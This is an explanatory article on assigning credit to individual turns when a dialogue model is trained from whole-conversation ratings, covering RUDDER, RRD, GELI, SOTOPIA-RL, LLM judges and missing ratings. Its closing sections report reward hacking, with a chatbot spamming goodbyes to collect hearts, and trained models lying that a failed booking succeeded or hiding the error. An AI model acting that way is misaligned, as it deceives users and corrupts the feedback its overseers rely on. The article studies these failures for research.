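Here R is a conversation's rating, r_t is the score of turn t, T is the number of turns, and the average runs over all rated conversations. This method is appealing because nobody has to label individual turns.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, find the scores indirectly. They train a network to predict the final result at every step, and credit each step with the change in the prediction. In the support conversation, the invented expected ratings from earlier can stand in for the predictions, starting from 3.6:

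| Turn | Prediction once sent | RUDDER's credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Clarifying question | 4.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Wrong suggestion | 3.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Right suggestion | 4.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Closing question | 4.7 | +0.4 | 0 |

The closing question gets +0.4 because the good news about the connection arrived just before it. As under the flat rule, such bonuses cancel out on average in training. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect predictions, every action keeps the advantage it had under the original reward. A correction at the end adds the last 0.3 stars, the gap between the prediction of 4.7 and the actual rating of 5, so the total always matches the actual rating. In tests on 52 Atari games, a standard training method reached a higher final score with RUDDER on 29 games and a higher one without it on the other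 23. The gains were clearest in games where the reward comes long after the action.

A much simpler method, IRCR (iterative relative credit refinement), scores a step by the average result of all past episodes that contain it. Among the 1,000 support customers in the eBay section, the greeting would get 3.6, the overall average, and the closing question would get 4.7 because mostly satisfied customers reach it. In long, open-ended conversations, hardly any situation occurs twice, so each turn gets its own conversation's rating, as under the flat rule.

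Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, fit the sum directly but use only a few turns at a time, which makes long episodes affordable. Their method (RRD) draws K of the T turns at random, adds up their scores, multiplies by T/K and compares the result with the rating. With 32 turns out of 160, for instance, it multiplies by five. They prove that

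RRD error = ordinary error + average of [ T² × V × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)) ]

where V is the variance of the scores within a conversation. The extra term disappears only if every turn gets the same score or the sample includes every turn. RRD therefore pulls the scores toward an equal split, and it pulls harder when the samples are small.

### What the total can't settle

Suppose every conversation contains a greeting and a closing, and these two turns together account for 8 points of every rating. Scores of 3 and 5 fit the data perfectly, as do 8 and 0, or −20 and 28. More ratings won't help as long as every conversation contains both turns. RRD would give each turn 4 points, but because of how it samples turns rather than anything the users did. If those two turns are the whole conversation and RRD samples one at a time, its squared error is 0 for an even split, 4 for scores of 3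 and 5, and 64 for 8 and 0.

A wrong split is harmless if it adds the same amount to the score of every message the system could send at that point, but it does damage if it favors one kind of message over another. If closing messages get 5 points and a further question about the fault gets 1, a policy that maximizes the score of its next message will learn to end conversations early.

The problem is worse for a reward model that takes the whole conversation history as input. It could assign the entire predicted rating to the last turn and zero to every other turn. The sum would be just as accurate, but training would again rely on a single reward at the end.

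There are also far more turns than ratings. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on 500 rated conversations with roughly 30,000 turns to score. Ren and colleagues call return decomposition "ill-posed" in practice for this reason. Some solutions fit the totals well but are of little use for training.

A rating may not be a sum of values for each turn. Ren and colleagues tested RRD on simulated robots, where the final reward was defined as the sum of hidden rewards for up to 1,000 steps, so a true split existed. RRD generally learned faster than RUDDER and IRCR, and it usually beat a version of itself without the pull toward equal shares. But a person's feelings about a half-hour call don't have to add up turn by turn. Under a sum, if every turn were worth half a point, a call with half as many turns would get half the rating.

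Turns can also depend on each other. In an earlier example, the customer gives five stars if the system both asks about the router light and suggests the reset, and two stars otherwise. No fixed scores for the two messages fit all the cases. A reward model that sees the history can fit them by giving the reset three stars if the question came first and zero if it didn't. The reset then gets all the credit for the three extra stars, even though the question was also needed.

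### Adding the listener's face

To check the scores for individual turns, Lee and colleagues ran a facial-expression classifier on the videos and compared the average score of turns that the listener met with a happy face to that of other turns. They also asked people to judge from the text alone whether the next message would make the listener feel good. Those judgments differed by 0.087 between the two groups of turns.

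| Method | Squared error of the total | Gap between happy-face turns and others |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for everyone | 245 | 0 |
| IRCR | 394 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | 286 | 0.003 |
| RRD | 172 | 0.007 |
| Facial expressions alone | 1,546 | 0.256 |
| RRD with facial expressions (GELI) | 177 | 0.063 |
| People reading the text | – | 0.087 |

RRD accounts for about 30% of the variation in the ratings, while RUDDER and IRCR do worse than always guessing the average. Yet RRD's scores barely separate the two groups of turns. They mostly stay close to their mean, as one would expect from the extra term in RRD's error. The human judgments use a different scale, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

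GELI adds a second error term to the first, with a target of 1 for a turn that drew a happy face and 0 for any other. This made the gap nine times as large but hardly changed the fit to the totals, so two quite different sets of turn scores can match the ratings about equally well. The larger gap doesn't show that GELI's scores are right, because its training used those same expressions.

The better test is what happens after training. Crowd workers read part of a conversation with several possible replies and marked every reply that met a criterion:

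| Source of the reply | Likely to make the user feel good | Would talk to it again | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-2 | 27% | 28% | 80% |
| Trained with RRD | 16% | 11% | 69% |
| Trained with facial expressions alone | 25% | 26% | 90% |
| Trained with GELI | 44% | 42% | 81% |

Here "untrained" means without this extra training. Decomposition alone made the model worse on all eight survey questions. One of its replies begins "Absolutely, I, like, totally get it, um," perhaps because the scores it was trained on hardly differed from one message to another. GELI clearly improved the model on six of the eight questions.

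The evidence is limited because Lee and colleagues trained each model only once. The crowd workers judged single written replies, and nobody had a half-hour conversation with the trained model and rated it at the end. The replies that people had actually given in the calls got only 16% on the first question, although most of those people's partners had rated the call highly. A text-only service would need another signal in place of the faces, such as the customer's next reply.

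### Asking a language model to divide the rating

A trainer can also ask a language model to split the rating instead of minimising a squared error. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) calls this LLM-GELI. The researchers give OpenAI's o3-mini the full transcript and the final rating, and ask it to score each of one speaker's messages as positive, negative or zero, with scores that add up to the rating. A second version adds written descriptions of the listener's behaviour, such as pitch, gaze, nods and facial expressions. The researchers then train a small text-only reward model to imitate these scores, and use it to train Llama-2.

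Descriptions of the listener's behaviour can change a turn's score. In one call, a speaker asks whether the other has finished college. The text-only version scores the question as neutral or slightly positive, presumably because it shows interest. The version that includes the listener's behaviour scores it as clearly negative, possibly because the listener showed some sign of discomfort.

Crowd workers again judged the trained models' replies, this time on three datasets: CANDOR, computer-generated small talk (SODA) and emotional support conversations (ESConv). These are the shares of replies that made them want to talk to the chatbot again:

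| Training | CANDOR | SODA | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-2 | 16% | 5% | 17% |
| RRD | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| GELI | 23% | 6% | 31% |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 20% | 4% | 31% |
| LLM-GELI with listener's behaviour | 21% | 6% | 40% |

On CANDOR, one of the two new versions came first on six of nine questions, but often by only a point or two over GELI. Their clearest advantage is that nobody has to write a rule that turns a smile into a number. On the emotional support data, the version with listener behaviour had a large lead on this question, but workers found only 77% of its replies sensible, compared with 92% for untrained Llama-2. These results come from single training runs, and the paper warns that small changes to the prompt can change the scores significantly.

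LLM-GELI cut the error of the total to about 25, compared with 172 for RRD. This may not be a like-for-like comparison, because the older methods' figures match those in the GELI paper to three decimals even though the test set had shrunk from 50 conversations to 40. More importantly, the score gap between happy-face turns and others was −0.001 for the text-only version and 0.012 with the listener's behaviour. On this measure, the text-only scores don't separate the turns, even though LLM-GELI fits the totals very well.

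### Multiplying the result by a message's importance

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, drop the requirement that the scores add up. They work with role-plays in which two language models have private goals, such as getting a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping trip. GPT-4o grades how well a speaker reached the goal, from 0 to 10. It then reads the whole dialogue and rates how important each of the speaker's messages was. The message's score is

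r_t = G × a_t

where G is the grade and a_t is the importance, between 0 and 1. If G is 8 and three messages have importances of 1, 0.5 and 0, they get 8, 4 and 0, for a total of 12.

The instructions sensibly limit the credit for messages sent after a speaker has reached the goal. These messages should get no more than 1 on a scale where a major contribution gets 3. In the support conversation, this would limit the credit for "did that help?"

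GPT-4o also scores each message for its effect on the relationship and on what the speaker learns. A reward model learns to predict the average of the three scores from the conversation up to that message, and its predictions serve as the reward for training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-4o as its partner, the trained model scored 7.17 for reaching its goals on 14 hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set of 90, compared with 6.97 and 8.19 for GPT-4o itself. Another training method scored slightly higher on the full set, at 8.41.

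Yu and colleagues also compared ways of dividing the credit, using a different partner and the hard scenarios:

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o only | 6.76 |
| Same score for every message | 5.61 |
| Full grade for one key message | 6.64 |
| Importance, with shares that add up to the grade | 6.74 |
| Importance, without that requirement | 7.21 |
| The same, plus relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

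Requiring the shares to add up removed the whole gain over imitation. This fits the earlier point that training credit doesn't have to be a fair division of the outcome. The poor result for equal scores is less relevant to GRPO's flat rule than it looks, because GRPO uses results from the current policy's own conversations, whereas here a reward model had to learn from old dialogues between two copies of GPT-4o.

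The formula for combining the three scores may have a flaw. Before averaging, it rescales each kind of score so the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If it rescales within each dialogue, as the notation seems to suggest, G cancels out. SAVOIR's rescaling has the same problem with failed negotiations.

GPT-4o both provided the training scores and graded the results, so human grades are an important check. Four people graded 28 conversations for each model. They also preferred the full method, but its lead over an earlier training method was 0.48 points in their grades, compared with 0.97 in GPT-4o's. Its lead over training on the goal score alone fell from 0.60 to 0.09, too small to mean much with so few conversations. The gains held up when Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with four other grading models.

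### When every judge knows the ending

Yu and colleagues support the scores for single messages by showing that different raters agree. Scores from different language models correlated with each other above 0.7. On 20 dialogues, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.64 to 0.77 with those of four people, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the instructions are clear and that the choice of model matters little.

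Agreement between judges is much weaker evidence that the scores are accurate. If an outage happened to end during the reset, the transcript would still show a suggestion, a restored connection and five stars. Every judge who reads it, human or not, will probably call the reset the key message and be wrong. Agreement can rule out random errors by one judge, but not errors that all the judges make because they read the same misleading transcript.

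*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) includes a judge for maths tutoring as a comparison method. The judge's prompt contains the solution to the problem as well as the finished conversation, and the judge must divide exactly 1.0 among the tutor's messages. No share can be negative, so the judge cannot record that a hint confused the student.

Extra information in a prompt can sway a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies the effect of leaving an earlier score in the prompt. In the one combination of model and task where it tested remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. Checking the facts may not prevent such errors either. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge could inspect a database after a transfer of 200 rows. When the prompt included a false hint from a supposed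 expert, the judge still confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it marked the run as a failure, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.70. A customer's rating is real information about the conversation, unlike that hint, but it could easily mislead a judge about a single turn.

Removing the ending from the prompt isn't a good solution, because the ending contains information about whether a message worked. When Yu and colleagues asked for scores based only on the conversation up to each message, the trained model reached 6.69, slightly below imitation. With the whole dialogue, it reached 7.81. Some of the luck also averages out, because the reward model has to predict the scores without seeing the ending. An outage that ends by chance during one reset in a hundred will do little harm. But if judges regularly overrate the kind of message that comes just before success, training on more transcripts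 will only make the reward model reproduce that mistake more precisely.

The way to find out is to rerun the conversation from the same point and compare what happens with the judge's scores. Zhang describes several methods from 2026 that prompt a language model to predict how the conversation would have gone without a given turn, and argues that stronger causal claims need calibration against branches that were actually restored and run.

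*The Trace Is the State* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for teams of language-model agents. It checks learned credit, and credit from removing parts of the record, against fresh continuations from the same point. For its own method and a learned critic, it uses 16 continuations with a separate random seed. The separate runs matter because checking a method against its own estimates can only show that it agrees with itself. The paper studies agents working together, so its results don't show how well a judge scores a conversation with a customer.

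A trainer could run the same test with simulated customers. For a given turn, they could run 16 conversations with the original message and 16 with a typical replacement, then compare the difference in average ratings with the judge's score. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.35 stars. That is too noisy to check a single turn, but a few hundred turns could show whether higher judge scores go with larger measured effects on ratings.

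The trainer should choose those turns at random or correct for how they were chosen. *TreeHCA* (2026) uses hindsight to decide which continuations to explore, then derives weights to correct the resulting bias, much as CausalMTA does for customer journeys.

### Maximizing one message at a time

Even a perfect split can teach the wrong behaviour if the policy chooses each message only by that message's score. Suppose the policy can start by asking about the router light or by suggesting a new cable. The question usually leads to a five-star conversation, which splits into 1 point for the question and 4 for a later reset. The cable suggestion leads to a three-star conversation, which splits into 2 points for the suggestion and 1 for a later apology. A policy that compares only the first messages' scores will suggest the cable, because 2 is more than 1.

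The theorem that RUDDER keeps the best policies applies to the total reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the immediate reward is enough only when the expected reward from all later steps is zero. This is true in RUDDER's ideal case, because the question's credit already includes the expected benefit of the reset it makes possible. But the ideal scores depend on how the policy will continue, so a reward model fitted once to old conversations gradually goes out of date, and the trainer has to update the scores as the policy changes.

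Another remedy is to credit each message with its own score plus the scores of all later messages. The question would then get 5 and the cable suggestion 3, which is the right order. Unlike the Shapley shares in SCAR, scores based only on the conversation so far can't change when a later message arrives, so a message's credit can safely leave out earlier scores. However, each message again gets credit for later luck and decisions, which is the noise the split was supposed to remove. The total also has to match a real rating, or a system could collect points by adding messages with small positive scores. RUDDER's correction at the end prevents this, but it requires a result for every new conversation.

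GELI and SOTOPIA-RL don't use that remedy. Their trainers have the policy write a reply at some point in an existing conversation, then score that reply with the reward model. In SOTOPIA-RL the policy writes 16 alternative replies, and the conversation isn't continued from any of them during that update. This takes much less computation, and Yu and colleagues argue that the reward model carries enough information about later turns because its training scores came from whole dialogues. Their results show that this can work reasonably well. But a message's importance score isn't the same as how much the message changes the expected result, so the guarantee for RUDDER's ideal case doesn't apply.

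The trained model's messages also grew from an average of 37 words to 77, and its conversations from about 14 turns to 20. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model didn't collapse into short, repetitive replies. The longer messages may also reflect the training method. If each message's whole reward depends on that message alone, the model has little incentive to leave anything for the next turn. In one of their examples, a single message about the blanket combines sympathy, practical information and a direct request. The model also became worse at keeping secrets. Its average score on the full set of scenarios fell from −0.09 to −0.61, on a scale from −10 (worst) to 0 (no secret revealed).

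## Conversations that end early

Many users leave before rating a conversation, so there is no rating to split among its turns. Counting only the conversations that lasted long enough to be rated introduces survivorship bias, which can make the worse of two messages look better.

Suppose the internet provider tests two openings on 100 customers each. Opening A asks for the account number, the router's model and a full description of the fault. Opening B asks only what colour the router light is. With A, 40 customers stay to the end and give an average of 4.6 stars. With B, 80 stay and give an average of 4.2, so A looks better if the provider compares only the ratings.

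Now suppose that everyone who left would have given two stars:

A: (40 × 4.6 + 60 × 2) / 100 = 3.04

B: (80 × 4.2 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 3.76

B wins clearly. It could even be at least as good for every customer, as in this breakdown:

| Customers | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 patient ones | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 40 less patient ones | leave (2) | 3.6 |
| 20 who leave either way | leave (2) | leave (2) |
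| Average of the ratings given | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Average over everyone | 3.04 | 3.76 |

B's average rating is lower only because the less patient customers stay long enough to give one.

The provider chose the openings at random, so the two groups were alike at the start, unlike the people who did and didn't click eBay's search ads. The selection happens later, because the opening affects who stays to give a rating. This also undermines the earlier argument that giving every turn the full result is right on average, which holds only if every conversation has a result. If the trainer drops unrated conversations, the average is 4.33, so opening A gets a credit of +0.27 and opening B gets −0.13. If the trainer counts each unrated conversation as a 2, the average is 3.4 and the update reverses direction, with A getting −0.36 and B getting +0.36.

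### Who leaves a rating

Real support chats show a similar gap. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) estimated customers' satisfaction from transcripts, and the estimates averaged 3.62 for the 537 sessions with a survey response and 2.91 for the 8,343 without one. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) made similar predictions for a live chat service and concluded that most customers who hadn't rated it were probably dissatisfied. The difference seems smaller in the 70,000 support conversations covered by *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), where rated conversations were slightly longer and somewhat more positive than unrated ones.

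Researchers could check these predictions only for customers who gave ratings. If customers who didn't give ratings express their annoyance differently, the estimates could be quite wrong. Many people finish a conversation and skip the survey, which is different from leaving early, but the trainer lacks an outcome in both cases.

### Advertising data without the non-buyers

An attribution report built only from journeys that ended in a purchase leaves out everyone who saw the ads and bought nothing.

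Suppose 10,000 people see ad C, 1,000 see ad D, and each ad appears in the journeys of 100 buyers. The report shows two equally successful ads, although 1% of the people who saw C bought something and 10% of those who saw D did. The missing piece is easy to see in the formula for the conversion rate:

P(buy | path) = P(path | buy) × P(buy) / P(path)

Buyers' records give P(path | buy), which is how common a path is among buyers. The other two terms require data on non-buyers too. A model trained on buyers alone could predict "buys" every time and never be wrong, so it can't learn which ads make a purchase more or less likely. If an irritating ad cuts sales from 150 to 100, a report on buyers alone still shows the ad in 100 successful journeys.

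Research datasets usually include non-buyers, but often not in their real proportion. *DCRMTA* (Tang, Wen and Jing, 2024) reports that 6.7% of journeys (435,810 of 6,514,319) end in a conversion in the raw version of a widely used dataset from the advertising company Criteo. In the processed version, the share is 10.1%, and the average journey has 4.0 touchpoints instead of 2.5, so the processing favoured longer journeys.

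Their other dataset comes from the shopping site Taobao. About half of its journeys convert (50,544 of 101,731), but a conversion there means three or more clicks, with no purchase required. A journey with more ads has more chances to reach three clicks, so longer journeys succeed partly by definition.

*Deep Neural Net with Attention for Multi-channel Multi-touch Attribution* (2018) reached an even split of buying and non-buying journeys by discarding some of the non-buying ones. An analyst who discards them at random and knows the fraction kept, *f*, can correct the predicted probabilities, because the true odds of buying are *f* times the odds in the balanced data. Balancing data with 6.7% buyers means keeping about 7% of the non-buyers, so a predicted 80% chance of buying corresponds to a true chance of about 22%. Without the correction, the model can still rank journeys correctly, but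 the gaps between their probabilities are wrong, and both Shapley values and removal effects depend on those gaps.

### Judging a message by the reply

Users very rarely give explicit feedback on single messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about one message in 1,000 on Meta's chatbot gets a "Love" reaction. But users do something after nearly every message, even if they only leave.

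Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used this to improve BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. They had 3.1 million messages from the bot and as many from users, and tried several simple rules for labelling each bot message good or bad. One rule called a message good if the user replied at all. Others set a minimum length for the reply, either five words or 20. The rest required at least five words and a certain sentiment or emotion, as judged by existing programs.

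For each rule, they trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far and the bot's message. They didn't retrain the bot. They had it write 20 possible replies and picked the one the classifier scored highest. Crowd workers compared the picks with the ordinary bot's replies, and GPT-3.5 checked them for various kinds of behaviour. The lead is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost:

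| A message is good if the user... | Lead over ordinary bot | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ordinary bot) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| replies at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| writes 20+ words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| writes 5+ words | +5 | 19% | 9.5% | 56% |
| writes 5+ words, not negative | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 60% |
| writes 5+ words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
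| writes 5+ words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Only the 20-word and joy rules beat the ordinary bot at the 5% significance level. Choosing messages that would get any reply brought no improvement and more controversy, possibly because provoking people gets them to answer. That rule had little room to help anyway, since its classifier already gave the ordinary bot's messages an average score of 0.957 out of 1. The 20-word rule had the largest lead but also made the bot unfriendly more often. The joy rule halved the share of controversial messages, though Pang and colleagues point out that avoiding controversy could mean avoiding serious subjects.

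They also tried labelling messages by how long the rest of the conversation lasted. The classifiers got at most 59.5% right on a balanced test, where guessing would get 50%, so they dropped those labels. This is the credit assignment problem again, because whether someone is still chatting ten turns later also depends on the many messages in between.

The experiment tested single replies. Pang and colleagues didn't put the new versions online, so nobody knows whether users would have stayed longer or liked the whole conversation better.

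Their rules avoid survivorship bias in one sense, because they count a user leaving against the bot. But they also label the last message of every conversation bad, even if it is a good goodbye.

### Reading what the user says next

More recent work uses the content of the user's reply. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) marked which user messages in 108 real chatbot conversations contained feedback on the previous answer. In the conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback. Most later feedback was negative. This may be partly because users who get a good answer straight away don't need to send a fifth message, which leaves more dissatisfied users in the longer conversations.

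Praise didn't always mean the answer was good either, since some users praised the model for answering harmful requests it should have refused. A standard method that encourages praised answers and discourages criticised ones gave mixed results.

Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the criticised answers using the user's complaint. They trained smaller models on the rewrites and compared them with models trained on new answers that didn't use the complaint. On a test of short questions, one model trained on WildChat data scored 6.86 when the answers used the complaints and 6.38 when they didn't. On longer, harder questions, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without, compared with 26.0 before this training. One possible reason they give is that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts its answers when the instructions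 are already clear.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model interpret the complaint itself. The model calculates how likely each word of its answer was, then does so again with the user's next message added to the prompt. The word's credit is

credit = log P(word | conversation, next message) − log P(word | conversation)

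For example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. Given the complaint, the extra words are less likely, so they get negative credit. If the user's next message is about something else, the credit is close to zero. This method divides credit within a turn and needs no rating or reward model.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, selected because they contained feedback, improved on all five benchmarks. For instance, its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a comparison of answers to general instructions. A smaller model trained on the same conversations gained more on that test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding prompts.

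About 6,000 of the original 20,000 conversations ended after one answer, so the method could not learn from them. It also can't learn from the last answer in any conversation if the user doesn't reply. An answer that makes people close the window therefore gets no credit, positive or negative, although one that makes them complain gets negative credit. In the example of the 100 customers who saw opening A, this kind of training could learn about the opening only from those who replied to it.

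*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how much can depend on how a user's departure is judged. A small language model worked in a simulated online shop by day. Each night it trained on the attempts that a separate judge model accepted after reading the simulated users' reactions. One version of the judge counted an attempt as a success when the user gave up politely, such as one who wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left with nothing. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three of these failures on the first night and then mostly stopped buying anything.

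The next version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict, and ignored silence and wordless departures. After two weeks, four of five runs scored 53 to 60, close to the 63 from training on the true outcome. But by day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22, while training on the true outcome still gave 62. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline. Clear reactions can also mislead. In a customer-service simulation where customers couldn't see whether their request had gone through, 80% of the attempts they accepted were failures.

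### Leaving because the problem is solved

Treating every departure as a failure is also wrong. Suppose opening A told customers about an outage in their area and when it would end. The 60 who left might well have been satisfied. If all 60 would have given five stars, A's true average is 4.84, and A is better than B.

Search engines faced this problem earlier. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, sampled Google searches after which the user clicked nothing and did not search again for 24 hours. Some of these searches may have succeeded, since someone who searches for "weather New York, NY" can read the forecast on the results page and leave. Engineers had generally counted them as failures. The researchers judged that a good enough results page could have answered 32% to 55% of the abandoned searches on phones, depending on the country, and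 19% to 32% on computers. Of the searches that could have been answered this way, Google's actual results clearly or possibly answered 70% on phones and 56% on computers. The researchers had to guess from the search terms what people wanted, and they meant the first set of figures as an upper bound.

The earlier conversation helps to interpret a user's departure. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) gives the example of a user saying "I am done". This suggests annoyance after several failures, but after several good exchanges it may mean only that the user has finished. Yet *TRACE* (2026), a system that searches agents' conversations for dissatisfied users, treats an abrupt ending as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction.

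Simulated users' exits are easier to interpret because someone writes the rules for when they leave. In *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a test for map assistants, a user who hears that Starbucks is 200 metres ahead can say thanks and leave, which counts as a natural ending. If the assistant only says "Hold on", the user leaves and the conversation counts as a failure. A policy trained with such users learns the rule-writer's assumptions about why people leave.

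### Correcting for missing outcomes

The simplest correction is to assign leavers a score, such as the two stars used for the openings, but the result then depends on that score. If leavers would have given both openings the same average rating, A and B tie when that average is 3.8, and B wins when it is lower. If we assume only that leavers' ratings would fall between one and five, A's true average could be from 2.44 to 4.84 and B's from 3.56 to 4.36, so we can't tell from the ratings which opening is better.

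A better outcome is one that the provider can observe for everyone, such as whether the router is online an hour later. Kongsilp suggests using later actions like returned purchases and cancelled bookings, which don't depend on politeness. But these signals arrive late and may have other causes.

Another correction gives more weight to ratings from the kinds of people who rarely leave one. If *p* is a customer's estimated chance of staying to give a rating R, and N is the number of customers including leavers, the estimate is

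average = (1/N) × Σ (R / p), summed over the ratings received

Suppose half of opening A's 100 customers were on a computer and half on a phone. Of the 50 on a computer, 35 stayed, and their average rating was 4.8. Of the 50 on a phone, five stayed, and their average rating was 3.2. Each computer rating gets a weight of 1/0.7 and each phone rating a weight of 1/0.1. The estimate is (35 × 4.8 / 0.7 + 5 × 3.2 / 0.1) / 100 = 4.0.

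That estimate is closer than 4.6 to the true value of 3.04, but still far too high. The method assumes that phone users who left would have given the same ratings, on average, as phone users who stayed, which statisticians call "missing at random". That assumption fails here because dissatisfaction itself made people leave. The estimate also depends heavily on five people, and would fall by 0.1 if one of them gave one star less.

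*Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) adds that everyone's chance of responding must be well above zero, although most surveys include a few people who never respond. In long conversations, the chance of staying to the end can be small even when few users leave at each turn. If 90% of users stay at each turn, 59% are left after five turns but only 12% after 20, so each remaining rating needs a weight of about eight. The trainer can estimate the chance of staying separately at each turn, using signs of frustration up to that point. This makes the assumption more plausible but still misses whatever the user didn't express.

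TikTok uses such weights for surveys that appear between videos. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict which users would answer a survey, then used its predictions to weight the answers when training another model to predict what users would say about a video. The number of surveys a user had previously submitted was one of the most useful predictors. After TikTok started using the survey predictions in its recommendations, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Those figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed.

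When people's answers affect whether they respond, analysts need a different kind of evidence. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) estimates what non-respondents would have said from how respondents' answers vary with how much they liked being interviewed. This also requires an assumption about how people who refuse resemble those who respond reluctantly.

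The most direct remedy is to ask customers who left early to rate the conversation. The provider could pick some at random for each opening and contact them the next day. If their ratings have a standard deviation of one star, 30 answers per opening are enough to estimate their average rating to within about 0.4 stars. For opening A, an average near two would be far below the tie at 3.8. Thousands more ratings from customers who stayed wouldn't provide this information.

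The random sample has to include people who left early, so a survey at the end of the chat won't work. If only 10 of the 30 people chosen answer, the provider again has ratings only from people willing to give them and must guess the rest. Following up several times with a small sample is therefore usually better than sending one email to everyone.

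## Training on the user's final approval

Publishers and affiliates paid by the last touch found ways to get closer to the sale. A dialogue system trained on users' approval could pick up similar habits without anyone planning them, in at least three ways:

| Route | Example from the support conversation | Does it depend on credit from later turns? |
|---|---|---|
| A late message collects credit | A gushing goodbye after the repair | No |
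| A message changes the rating itself | "Your line is fixed now," when it isn't | No |
| An early message prepares a later gain | A warning that repairs take three days, so that one hour seems impressive | Yes |

Better credit assignment helps with only some of this. If a goodbye has no effect on the rating, training on fresh conversations that credits each message with the full result won't favor it on average. But the false claim "your line is fixed now" raises the rating from a customer who believes it, so even a method that perfectly measured every message's effect on the rating would reward it.

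### Goodbyes that collect hearts

The clearest case of a late message collecting credit comes from Meta's chatbot. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users often give when closing a conversation on a friendly note. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and tested them on live users:

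| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | How often the model said "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The paper calls repeated lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the trainer didn't want.

The extra goodbyes could account for a lot of the gain, though probably not all of it, because the most visible change was a more bubbly tone. At the usual rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, a 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. If the last column is a share of messages, the model also said "bye" about 2,080 more times per 100,000 messages. One extra heart for every 74 extra goodbyes would explain the whole increase.

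Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, which made hearts look like a sensible target. The reward model's predictions for ten earlier chatbots also had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in actual hearts. But people who like the chatbot may both give hearts and come back. If so, getting more hearts from users wouldn't necessarily make them return. Helpfulness and safety scores fell when the weight on hearts increased.

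### The booking that failed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies messages that change the rating itself. In one of its four tasks, a simulated user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking program always returns an error, which the user can't see. The system can admit the failure or hide it.

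A language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The training program averages the ratings in each conversation, then labels every reply in the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and every reply in the bottom sixteenth thumbs down. Training makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and the cycle repeats with new conversations.

This is close to the flat rule, except that it ignores the middle seven-eighths of the data, so it can spread a rare behavior quickly. Suppose 5% of conversations contain a lie about the booking, and those get the highest ratings. Only the top 6.25% of conversations count as a thumbs up, so the ones with the lie would make up 80% of the positive examples.

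The model that Williams and colleagues started from, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases outside one of the other tasks. Within a few rounds it had learned three ways to avoid admitting the error:

- It told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- It carried on as if nothing had happened, for example by asking for more details.
- It cast doubt on whether the user should go at all.

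Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful across the four tasks.

The setup favored lying. The booking program never worked, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest another booking, so the system had little to offer in an honest reply. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, and they don't claim to estimate how common it would be in practice. The training gave no extra credit to the end of a conversation. It rewarded the lie, wherever it came, because the user couldn't check it.

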